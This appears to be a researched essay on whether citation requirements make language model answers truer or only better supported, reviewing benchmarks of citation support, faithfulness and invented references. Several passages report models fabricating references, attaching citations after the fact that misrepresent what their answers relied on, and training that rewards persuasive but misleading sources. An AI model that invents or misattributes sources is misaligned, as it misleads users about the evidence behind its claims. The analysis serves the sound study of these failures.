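# Does requiring citations make language model answers more truthful or only more defensible?

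## What a citation requirement asks for, and how a cited answer can still be false

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. Many people now use these models to look things up, but the answers read fluently whether or not they are right. Researchers call the false but plausible parts hallucinations. One common remedy is a citation requirement, in which the developer or user tells the model to attach a source to each claim, meaning each statement that someone could check on its own. Search assistants such as Bing Chat and Perplexity had adopted the practice by early 2023, and so have the "deep research" agents that now write long reports from many web pages. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) gave two reasons for wanting citations. Readers can check the answer, and a model that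 sticks to the passages it cites should make fewer mistakes. A system can make its answers easier to check without making fewer mistakes.

How much of an answer needs a source is partly a matter of taste. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) wanted one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what seems obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. In *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), however, experts in 32 fields reviewed AI answers to their own questions claim by claim and thought that 17–22% of the claims needed no citation.

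Suppose someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out. Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and the album appeared in November 1968, so the answer is 25. Here are four answers a model might give, with made-up citations.

| Answer | Cited source | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | An encyclopedia entry with his date of birth and the album's release date | Yes | Yes |
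| 25 | A review of the album that contains no dates | Yes | No |
| 26 | A fan page with the right release date and the wrong birth year, 1942 | No | Yes |
| 24 | A biography, complete with author and page number, that nobody ever wrote | No | No |

A reader who checks the citations will quickly find that the biography doesn't exist. They will also find that the review doesn't support the answer citing it, although that answer is correct. The fan page is a harder problem because it supports a false answer, so checking it makes the reader more confident in that answer.

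### Truth, support, source reliability and faithfulness

A claim is true when it matches the world. The answer 25 is true because of when Harrison was born, whatever anyone cites for it. A source supports a claim when a reader of the source would agree that it contains what the claim asserts. A source can therefore support a false claim, as the fan page supports 26. Source reliability is how often a source is right on the points for which answers cite it. A fan page could be right about every track listing but unreliable on birthdays, and only its accuracy on birthdays matters for the question above.

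A citation is faithful when the model's answer depended on the source, and unfaithful when the model or its software matched the source to an answer already settled. In the case of the encyclopedia entry, the model may have read the entry and subtracted one date from the other to get 25, or it may have already had 25 from its training and then picked a page that agreed. The printed text is identical either way. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls citing to fit a prior answer post-rationalization.

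One way to tell the difference is to change the source. If the birth year in the entry is changed to 1940, a model that relied on the entry should now answer 28 or turn to other evidence. An earlier version of the same paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), proposes this as a necessary condition of faithfulness. Its formal definition also requires the source to support the claim. Keeping reliance and support separate is more useful here, because a model can rely on a page and misread it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can misreport its sources: an omission, where a piece of text influenced the answer but the model does not list it, and a false attribution, where the model lists a piece that had no influence.

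### Three ways to attach a citation

The simplest method is to have the model recall references from memory, without fetching any documents. Malaviya and colleagues included one such system, GPT-4 instructed to give a web address for each citation. The addresses were on sensible sites, such as nasa.gov for astronomy and nih.gov for medicine, but the pages usually had nothing to do with the claim. Recall from memory doesn't guarantee that a cited work supports the claim, or even that it exists. It does let the model use everything it learned in training, and the experts in that study marked answers from GPT-4 on its own as useful more often (about 87–89%) than answers from systems that had to retrieve documents first (73–80%).

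More often the system retrieves documents, by web search or from a fixed collection, and the model reads them and cites them as it writes. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 58% of the methods that draw on external evidence retrieve it before writing. If the software accepts only citations to retrieved documents, every cited document exists and its text was available to the model. Some systems also restrict quotations to the exact words of the retrieved pages. One example is GopherCite, a DeepMind model that Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*.

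But a real document, or even a real quotation, may not support the sentence that cites it. A model can also read a page before answering without relying on it. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can read five retrieved pages and use none of them. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not try to ensure that the quoted evidence was the model's reason for its claim. Wallat and colleagues likewise say that when models cite sources as they write, the citations may be faithful to what the model relied on, but this is not guaranteed. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations appeared to be unfaithful.

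The remaining method is to write the answer first and search for a match afterwards. In one version, Gao and colleagues had a model answer from memory and then gave each sentence whichever of 100 retrieved passages matched it best. Every sentence then cites a real passage, but the best match may still not support the sentence. The citation cannot be faithful, because the answer existed before the search began. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) also had their system edit any part of the draft that the retrieved evidence did not support. This is a partial exception, because a sentence rewritten to agree with a page does depend on that page.

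Saxena and Gaur (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing during writing with adding citations afterwards on four datasets. Citing during writing gave more precise citations but was slower, while adding them afterwards gave higher coverage. With both methods, citation quality depended mainly on retrieval. The comparison measured whether sources supported the answers, so it doesn't show which method produces fewer false claims.

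### How researchers came to measure support

The distinction between truth and support is older than language models. Wikipedia's volunteers cannot tell whether an anonymous editor is an expert or a vandal, so they required everything in an article to have already appeared in a published source. Simson Garfinkel, in MIT Technology Review's *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* (2008), quoted the policy of the time: "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth." He also described how other editors kept changing the entry on Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, to say he was a film director. Lanier had made one short experimental film and knew he was not a director, but his own knowledge did not count as a source. The correction stuck after the website Edge published an essay in which he complained about the error.

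Larry Sanger, who helped start Wikipedia, told Garfinkel that the early footnotes were meant "to establish a point to the satisfaction of the [other] contributors", not to help the reader. The slogan now survives only in a note to Wikipedia's verifiability policy. Wikipedia's essay *Verifiability, and truth* looks back on the slogan and explains that a published source was necessary for inclusion but never sufficient. It concedes that errors got in because reliable publications had printed them.

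Liu and colleagues took the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia, whose policy requires that a source directly support the material and that it be reliable. When researchers built measures for language models, they kept the requirement of direct support but mostly left out reliability.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) gave the definition that later work builds on, which they called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The definition allows some inference, as in their example of Harrison's age, where the hearer has to do the subtraction. Annotators first see the statement without its source and decide whether it is clear enough to judge ("he was 25" is not, unless one knows who and when).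 Then they read the source and mark the statement as attributable only if all of it follows. A statement fails if its wording is misleading, context is missing or a detail is slightly altered. The researchers deliberately did not judge whether statements were factual, and left the quality of the source to other measures.

AIS gives a yes or no for one statement. Two papers from the spring of 2023 turned it into scores for whole answers. Liu and colleagues used human judges, while Gao and colleagues built an automatic benchmark, ALCE, with 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Both papers report citation recall, the share of claims fully supported by their citations, and citation precision, the share of citations that help support their claim. In practice, both treat each sentence as one claim.

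Here is the calculation on three invented sentences:

1. Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. (Cites page A for his date of birth, page B for the release date, and page C, about the cover art.)
2. It was the first solo album by any of the Beatles. (Cites page D, which has only that it was Harrison's first.)
3. It came out in November 1968. (Cites page B.)

Pages A and B together support the sentence about Harrison's age, and page B supports the one about the release date. Page D does not fully support the sentence that cites it, so citation recall is 2 out of 3 sentences, or 67%. Citation precision is 3 out of 5 citations, or 60%. A and B both count under the age sentence because it would lose its support if either were removed, and B counts again under the release date sentence. C does not count because the age sentence is supported without it, and D does not count because its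 sentence is not fully supported.

All three sentences are true. Now suppose that page A, which still has only his date of birth, gives the year as 1942, one year too early, and so the answer gives his age as 26. Recall is still 67% and precision 60%, but one of the three claims is now false.

ALCE replaces the human judge with a model called TRUE, which decides whether one text follows from another. The model's name could suggest that a supported answer is true, as could the paper's description of citation recall as a score that "entails a well-supported and truthful answer". That holds only if the cited passages are right. ALCE guards against this confusion by scoring correctness separately, against reference answers. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites an objection to the yes-or-no verdict from the CiteEval benchmark, which argues that simple entailment is a poor proxy for citation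 quality.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to browse the web and cite what it found. They had a good reason to measure whether sources support a claim, because judging an arbitrary claim is very hard, while comparing it with a handful of sources is much easier to do and to specify, so human raters agree more. They also warned that training on such ratings rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

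Since then, some papers have used the language of factual accuracy for measures of citation support. *Nomad* (2026), a system for automated research, has a "factuality" score that records whether the cited sources support the claims. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests judge models, which are language models that give the verdict in place of a person. In one of its prompts, the judge is described as a fact-checker assessing "factual accuracy" but has to decide only whether the facts appear at the cited address. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports "Fact Check" scores of 24% to 77% for deep research agents, which are also rates of support. Such checks can fail a true claim or pass a false one. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes support from truth, and adds that claims that are left out or too vague to check are not scored at all.

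### What support contributes to truth

Simple probability connects the two. Every claim in an answer is either supported or unsupported, so the share of true claims is

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported)

where P(true | supported) means the share of supported claims that are true. This term is more or less source reliability under another name. If a claim repeats what its source contains, the claim is right when the source is right.

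Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model supports 80% of its claims with sources. If 95% of the supported claims and 70% of the unsupported ones are true, the total is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90, so 90% of its claims are true. Its developer then requires a source for nearly every claim. The model now supports 95% of its claims, but it does so by citing weaker pages, and only 85% of the supported claims are true. With the unsupported ones still at 70%, the total is 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.8425, or about 84%. A support score would rise by 15 percentage points even though the share of false claims rose from 10% to about 16%.

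If the sources had stayed as good as before, the same push would have raised the share of true claims to about 94%. The share would have stayed at 90% if about 91% of the supported claims had been true. So we can't tell from a support figure alone whether a citation requirement lowers the share of true claims, because that also depends on how many of the supported and unsupported claims are true.

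Neither of those rates is safe to guess. Unsupported claims, for one, are often right. When Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer ambiguous factual questions from memory and attached citations afterwards, citation recall was 26.7%, against 73.6% when it read five passages first. Yet the answers from memory contained 38.3% of the correct short answers on the reference list, and the answers written from passages contained 40.4%. Support nearly tripled and correctness barely moved. (The correctness figure mixes truth with coverage, since it counts right answers found and ignores wrong ones added.)

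Answers supported by their citations can still often be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported by their quotations, but a separate rating of the same answers found only 22.4% truthful. Even if all the truthful answers were supported, at most about 38% of the supported answers were true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan. The page was accurate, and raters accepted it as support for a claim that is false when taken literally. Menick and colleagues thought the requirement to quote was partly to blame, because hardly anyone publishes a page saying that Red Bull does not make wings grow, which leaves the model with nothing to quote for the true answer. On ordinary questions,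 a larger share of the supported answers would be true.

The identity does not include citation faithfulness. It depends only on whether each claim is true and whether the cited page supports it, so two models that give the same answers with the same citations get the same score, even if they arrived at them differently.

Whether an answer came from the cited source still matters to anyone deciding whether to believe it. Wallat and colleagues want citations that let users judge an answer by the credibility of its source, which works if the answer came from that source. If the model already had the answer and the citation was added afterward, a credible citation shows only that at least one credible page agrees. That is weaker evidence, and it is weaker still if the software searched only for agreement and passed over pages that disagreed. The difference also matters when a source changes.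 Once someone corrects Harrison's birth year on the fan page, a model that relied on the page will start answering 25, but a model that learned 26 in training can keep that answer and cite another page.

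## What happens to error rates when a model must cite

A developer who wants a chatbot to cite its sources usually gives the model access to search and instructs it to attach sources to its claims. Often the developer also trains the model further on cited answers, or adds a second program that checks the citations before the user sees them. If the new version makes fewer mistakes, any of these changes could be responsible. Search might lower the error rate even if the model never showed its sources, and an instruction to cite might raise it if the model can't look anything up.

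To isolate the effect of requiring citations, an experimenter would give one model the same questions and documents twice, ask for citations in only one of the runs, remove them, and score both sets of answers for truth. Few experiments come close to this. The best-documented recent experiment varies search but requires citations in every condition.

### Adding search when citations are already required

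Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) put together 950 opening questions for *HALLUHARD*, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. They chose subjects where the answer often depends on details that few web pages repeat. A second language model read each of the first two answers and asked a follow-up question, so every conversation had three turns. Each question came with an instruction to cite. In the legal version, for example, every sentence that relied on an outside source had to end with a citation.

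For law, research and medicine, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions per subject and sampled up to five cited claims from each answer, for at most 1,500 claims in total. For each claim, a judge model ran up to five rounds of web searches and fetched the full text of likely sources, including PDFs. It checked first whether the cited work existed as described, and second whether the work contained what the answer attributed to it. A claim had to pass both checks. Under the judge's instructions for legal claims, a wrong year or page number failed the first check, and a description that the source supported only in part failed the second. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead read whole answers and failed any that installed, imported or called software that does not exist.

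Two postgraduate students checked the judge on more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The judge agreed with their consensus 97.0% of the time on whether a reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time, so the judge was about as good as a person at the first check and a little worse at the second.

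Here are the failure rates for the two models that the researchers ran both with and without search. They are percentages of claims, except in the programming row, where they are percentages of answers.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
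| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average error rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose in two cases, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on law and by 3.3 points for Opus on programming. With at most 1,500 claims and 600 programming answers, differences that small could easily be chance. GPT-5.2's rate on law without search also varied between 25.7% and 33.5% depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed it. The results therefore show no benefit from search in those two cases, but they aren't strong evidence that it did harm.

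For research papers, Fan and colleagues also reported the two kinds of failure separately. Opus's reference failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content failures only from 73.8% to 51.6%. The two kinds overlap because a claim that cites a nonexistent paper normally fails on content too. Subtracting reference failures from total failures leaves the claims that cited a real work but misreported it. Their share fell from 45.4% to 22.6% for Opus but barely changed for GPT-5.2, from 47.2% to 46.2%, so nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from citing works that exist. The researchers noticed that GPT more often retrieved research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages.

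Except for programming, these rates count unsupported claims, not false ones, so a true claim fails if the model gets the year of the paper wrong. This matters most for the figures without search, where the model has to remember both a fact and the details of a publication that contains it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 out of 100 claims are true with or without search. The model gives an accurate, supporting reference for 40 of the true claims from memory and for 70 with search. The failure rate then falls from 60% to 30%, as it did for Opus, while the number of false claims stays at 20.

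Part of the real drop is probably a drop in false claims, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, letting the model read passages improved support far more than correctness. The programming rates come closer to measuring truth, because a function either exists or doesn't. Search halved the rate for GPT-5.2 but didn't reduce it for Opus.

Outside programming, failure rates also rose as the conversations went on. In research conversations without search, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in a later one. Both models in the table date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better, since the rate fell from 71.8% to 58.8% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 (without search or extended reasoning). But every model in the test had to cite, so we can't tell from these differences how the instruction to cite affected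 failure rates.

### Adding the instruction when the documents stay the same

Outsiders cannot easily test the effect of requiring citations on commercial search assistants, because these cite sources whether or not anyone asks. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers to mental health questions, added the words "List your Sources." to its English questions. The average number of citations rose from 27.3 to 37.2 for ChatGPT but changed less for Perplexity (9.2 to 10.3) and Google's AI Overviews (13.4 to 12.3). The comparison did not measure errors.

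Comparing models that cite a lot with models that cite less is not much help either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), every chatbot had the same instruction to cite. GPT-5 had a citation rate of 97.8% and an accuracy of 85.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro had a citation rate of 84.7% and an accuracy of 93.7%. *Cited but Not Verified* found a similar pattern for support among deep research agents. GPT-5 Mini produced the most citations, 1,272, but OpenAI's models had support rates of only 39–59%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 77%, though it completed fewer of the tasks. These models differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute the results to citation. Comparing cited and uncited answers from a single product, as researchers have done with AI Overviews, has a related problem, because the two groups may answer different kinds of questions.

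The most direct test on large commercial models is from 2024. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, gave seven models long documents with questions about them, 1,000 questions in all, in English and Chinese. Each model answered once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that asked it to cite particular sentences. The researchers removed the citations and had GPT-4o score both answers against a reference answer. They then calculated what they called the correctness ratio:

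correctness ratio = (score with citations ÷ score without citations) × 100%

All seven models had an average ratio below 100%, which means their cited answers were worse on average. The ratio was 88% for GPT-4o, 99% for Claude 3 Sonnet, and between 86% and 96% for the other five.

This score measures truth more closely than a support score does, but it also rewards completeness. GPT-4o's largest drop was in summarizing government reports, from 61.3 to 46.0, while its score on a set of Chinese search questions fell only from 83.3 to 81.0. Some of the loss may therefore come from material left out of the cited answers rather than from new mistakes.

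The two prompts also differed in more than the request for citations. In the cited version, every sentence of the document had a number, the model had to put tags around each of its statements, and the prompt included one worked example. Zhang and colleagues attributed the drop to the task being different from those in the models' training. They also trained two smaller models on cited answers, which scored 107% and 109% of what matching models scored after training on the same answers without citations. Those results reflect the effect of training rather than of an instruction to cite.

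The results for one of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B, are puzzling. Zhang and colleagues reported a score of 52.1 with citations, but *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported 71.7 on the same benchmark. Both papers give 60.2 as the score without citations, so the instruction to cite looks harmful in one and very helpful in the other. The two scores with citations differ by almost 20 points, more than twice the largest average drop that Zhang and colleagues found for any model, so a ratio of 95% or 96% on this benchmark is weak evidence.

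A cleaner comparison comes from *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), though it used small models, and recordings instead of web pages. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions about short video and audio clips, then repeated them with an instruction to cite, after each sentence, the seconds of the clip that it came from. Accuracy here means picking the right option, so it measures truth. It fell with the citation instruction in all three reported comparisons.

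Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, tried a milder instruction on models answering from memory. They added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia." to the question, naming a source but not asking for a reference for each claim. With that phrase, ChatGPT's exact-match score rose by 1 point on a set of trivia questions and by about 2 points on Natural Questions, another standard set. The wording mattered more than the mention of a source, since a prompt that asked for a direct quote from Wikipedia lowered the trivia score from 77.8 to 70.1. The researchers tried many phrasings, so the small gain from one of the better ones may be partly luck.

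They also checked answers by hand and found hallucinations in 20% of those that shared the least wording with Wikipedia and 6% of those that shared the most. This doesn't show that quoting prevents mistakes, because a model is likely to be both more accurate and closer to Wikipedia's wording on subjects that its training data covers well.

The table lists some of these results: long-document scores from Zhang and colleagues, video and audio scores from Yan and colleagues, and trivia scores from Weller and colleagues.

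| Model | Task | Score without the instruction | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Long documents | 78.2 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Long documents | 78.3 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Long documents | 65.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Video clips | 72.3 | 55.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Video clips | 77.0 | 75.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Audio clips | 76.3 | 70.7 |
| ChatGPT (2023) | Trivia from memory, "according to Wikipedia" | 77.8 | 78.8 |

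MiniCPM-o's loss on video is only four questions out of 300 and could be chance. Qwen2.5-Omni's is 51 out of 300, which is too many to dismiss as chance. Qwen2.5-Omni also often failed to follow the instruction, giving a valid time span in only 31% of its video answers. When it gave a time span for an audio clip, it copied the example from the prompt about a quarter of the time. A small model that has trouble with the format may have less capacity left for the question, in which case stronger models would lose less. Claude 3 Sonnet's result is consistent with this explanation, but GPT-4o's isn't.

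*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains when two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, were asked to cite. On yes-or-no questions in biomedicine, the score rose from 38.6 without citations to 81.8 with a plain instruction to cite. But random guessing would score near 50, so something other than missing knowledge must have lowered the score without citations. The models also tended to leave out the citations on these questions, so it is hard to credit citing for the improvement.

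For other types of question, Yeginbergen and colleagues scored how closely an answer's wording matched a reference answer, which is a poor guide to truth. Those scores rose with citations on the biomedical questions. On ExpertQA's summary questions, they were 17.5 without citations and between 16.6 and 17.6 with them, depending on the method.

There appears to be no controlled comparison on the leading models of 2026. Someone with access to one of these models could run it fairly easily by keeping the retrieved pages fixed and changing only whether the model is told to cite. Scoring every claim for truth would take the most work, since it would include claims the model leaves uncited when citing is optional.

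### Citations that arrive in the question

Another group of experiments puts the citation in the user's message and watches how the model reacts. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built a benchmark of this kind called AuthorityBench. They took 110,282 claims from existing datasets on general knowledge, science, law and medicine, some true and some false, and attached either a real or a fabricated citation. A citation consisted of an author, a venue such as a journal, and a year. This gives a two-by-two design with about 55,000 prompts in each cell:

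| | Real citation | Fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | The claim is right and the publication exists | The claim is right but the publication does not exist |
| **False claim** | The claim is wrong but the publication exists | The claim is wrong and the publication does not exist |

Each claim also appears without a citation, as a baseline. Three small models answered the full set, and four others, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, answered a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts. A judge model with the correct label for each claim decided whether the response was a hallucination, so the score is meant to measure truth.

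All seven models made more errors on true claims with a fabricated citation than on true claims without citations. The error rate rose by 22.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 19.6 for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.2 for Gemma 4 31B, and between 3 and 4 for the other three. Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by 2.8 to 15.6 points. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference.

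None of these models had to cite anything, so the results don't show that citation requirements backfire. The user supplied the citation, and the experiment measured whether it changed the model's judgment of a claim. The prompt also contained no text from the cited work, so the model had no evidence to read even when the work was real. A model that must cite is normally given pages and chooses which to use. Khurana and colleagues conclude that citations make retrieval systems less accurate on claims they would otherwise get right, but an experiment that adds only a name and date to a question can't establish that.

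The result is more relevant to a user who pastes in a bogus reference, and perhaps to long conversations in which a model rereads bogus references it wrote earlier. Putting "According to [source]" before a claim was one of the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models. A similar phrase helped slightly in the experiment by Weller and colleagues, but there it was used to instruct the model what to draw on, not to support a particular claim.

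The benchmark has weak points even as a study of how models react to citations. It counts a citation as "real" if the publication exists, whether or not it supports the claim. The general knowledge claims came from a dataset based on Wikipedia, which had no academic citations to use, so the researchers borrowed authors, venues and years from the other three subjects. Overall, about half the citations came from a different subject than the claim. A model can reasonably object when someone cites a medical paper for a fact about a film. The fabricated citations were mismatched too, so some of the errors with either kind may be reactions to the mismatch. This matters most for the finding that real citations do harm, because many of those citations had nothing to do with the claim.

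The baselines are also odd, because both models made more errors on true claims than on false ones. With no citation, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 32.1% of the true claims wrong and 17.0% of the false ones, and Phi-4 Mini got 35.9% and 21.5% wrong. Many of these claims are exam questions with the correct answer filled in, and a third is a surprisingly high error rate for a capable model that only has to agree with them. The scoring may also be counting things other than factual mistakes, such as hedging or quibbling about a claim's wording.

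The judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model that returned a single verdict on each response. If a model replies that it can't find the cited paper and therefore doubts a true claim, it is right about the paper, but the judge may mark the response as a denial of the claim. The results for false claims fit this explanation in some models. Fabricated citations lowered error rates on false claims for Llama, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini, by 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama. If fake citations made a model more likely to question any claim, it would do worse on true claims and better on false ones, as these three did. Averaged over true and false claims, Claude's error rate rose by about 4 points, compared with 15 on true claims alone.

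Two researchers annotated 1,500 responses by hand, but the 90.7% agreement the paper reports seems to be between the two of them, not between them and the judge. The paper also describes true claims with fabricated citations as the worst condition for every model, but this is not true of two models in its own results. Gemma 3 4B had an error rate of 24.1% in that condition and 42.2% on false claims without a citation. For DeepSeek V3.2, the rates were 16.3% and 19.4%.

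An earlier benchmark, FalseCite, paired fabricated citations with false claims only, in 82,000 prompts. Khurana and colleagues report that the citations consistently increased hallucination in the three models tested. In AuthorityBench, fabricated citations increased it in three of seven models. Whether a fake citation makes a model more or less likely to accept a claim seems to depend on the model.

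### The effect of the instruction itself

No experiment that varied the instruction to cite gives good reason to think it makes models much more truthful. When a model had the same material either way, its scores were usually lower with the instruction, by anywhere from less than 1 point to 17. The gains were either small enough to be chance or probably had another cause. The evidence of harm is also weak, because the largest losses came from a small model that couldn't follow the format and from a 2024 benchmark that changed the format along with the request for citations. For a current model with good documents, the most likely effect on truthfulness is close to zero, and a small loss is more likely than a small gain.

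The instruction could still lower the error rate indirectly, by leading models to search more often. Many assistants now decide whether to search, and one that has to produce a source may search when it would otherwise have answered from memory. None of these experiments measured how often that happens.

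## Invented references and real sources that do not support the claim

### References written from memory

When a model has to cite a source without looking anything up, it writes the reference as it writes everything else, by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. References are easy to imitate because they follow strict formats and the same names recur. A model trained on thousands of image recognition papers learns which authors, conferences and title words tend to appear together, and it can combine them into a convincing reference even if it never learned the details of any particular paper.

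In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models cite papers that don't exist. They asked 13 models, nearly all from 2025, for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science, and collected 331,809 references. A program searched for each title in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and marked the reference as invalid unless it found a title more than 90% similar. About half (50.29%) were invalid. The rate was 14% for DeepSeek V3.1, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The researchers checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and agreed with the program on 392 of them.

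The models did best on famous papers, whose references appear many times in the training data. The share of invalid references rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, presumably because the training data contained few mentions of the newest work. The share also varied by subject, averaging 29% in computational linguistics and 80% in digital libraries. Turning on web search for some requests made no consistent difference, but the researchers used a third-party service and warned that the setting might not have activated the models' full search tools.

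These rates measure only whether a work with the cited title exists. A reference with the right title and the wrong authors passes, and so does a reference to a real paper that has nothing to do with the claim. The request also called for a fixed number of references, which pushed a model to invent some if it could not recall enough real ones. Xu and colleagues describe the rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. But requiring a source for every claim puts similar pressure on a model without search.

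Some invented references get into print. A NeurIPS 2025 paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, supposedly published in the *Journal of Software Engineering* in 2023. Xu and colleagues couldn't find it in any major database, and they suspected a language model had invented it because the author names and journal title were so generic. They found it while checking 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. After a month of manual checking, they confirmed 603 references to works that nobody could trace and 136 with wrong details. The share of papers with at least one bad reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025.

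The timing suggests that AI tools caused the increase but doesn't prove it, since people also make such errors without them. A 2022 security paper cited one of the untraceable works before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Another 16 papers gave the same wrong title for a well-known study, and the researchers think the error came from the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers.

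### Which details go wrong

A bad reference can still have some real parts. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics and checked each part separately. They used a bibliographic database and, in doubtful cases, had a second model search the web. The resulting verdicts matched those of two experts on 93% of a sample of 200. The table gives the share of correct details when each model had to supply 15 references at once. A DOI is a permanent code that identifies a publication.

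| Part of the reference | Lowest of the nine models (%) | Highest of the nine models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| Journal or conference | 12.5 | 38.6 |
| Title | 10.9 | 40.2 |
| Year | 21.5 | 40.6 |
| DOI | 6.4 | 53.5 |
| Whole reference | 0.4 | 8.0 |

Every model was least accurate on authors. One likely reason is that an author list contains several names to reproduce, while a model can sometimes infer the correct year from roughly when a topic was popular. The citation format, such as APA or IEEE, made no measurable difference.

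References were less accurate when models had to supply more of them. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got 10.5% of its references entirely right when it had to supply five and 8.0% when it had to supply 15. The first two references in a list were the most accurate. Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect of list length, but their shortest list had 10 references, and a model may have already listed most of the papers it can cite accurately by that point.

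All nine models are fairly small. Stronger models get more whole references right, though not always enough to be reliable. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compares the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines with the records in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and reports that 49.34% were correct in every detail. A reference with even a small typing error counted as wrong, while an accurate one counted as correct even if the study it cited was irrelevant.

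Chen and colleagues also looked inside Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for the origin of these errors. They first trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity while it processed one part of a reference, such as the author list. Given a correct and an incorrect example of that part, a classifier ranked the incorrect one as more suspect 81% to 92% of the time. On any other part, it did little better than chance. For example, a classifier trained on author lists couldn't spot wrong titles, which suggests that the model doesn't have one general signal for a bad reference.

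They then looked for individual neurons whose activity went with errors. For each neuron, they calculated how much it contributed to the output of its layer:

contribution = |*a*| × ‖*w*‖ ÷ ‖*y*‖

Here *a* is the neuron's activity, *w* is the set of weights that carry its signal onward, and *y* is the layer's total output. The researchers kept the neurons whose contribution helped predict errors in more than 12 of 20 random subsamples of the data. Of about 1.77 million neurons, this left 224 for titles, 78 for authors and as few as 30 for DOIs.

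Finally, they turned these neurons up or off and had the model write new references. Raising the title neurons to four times their normal activity cut the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%, while turning them off raised it to 82.8%. Turning off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%.

This is weak evidence for a cure. Each condition produced only about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references. Turning off the neurons for years and for journals made the years and journals slightly less accurate. When the researchers turned off the same number of random neurons, correct titles fell by 16 points, a bigger change than any of the gains, so results on a test this small may vary a lot. Amplifying neurons had a larger effect, but the researchers did not compare it with amplifying random neurons. Amplifying the title neurons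 also reduced correct author lists to zero, which looks more like general damage to the model than a specific effect on invented titles.

### What searching fixes

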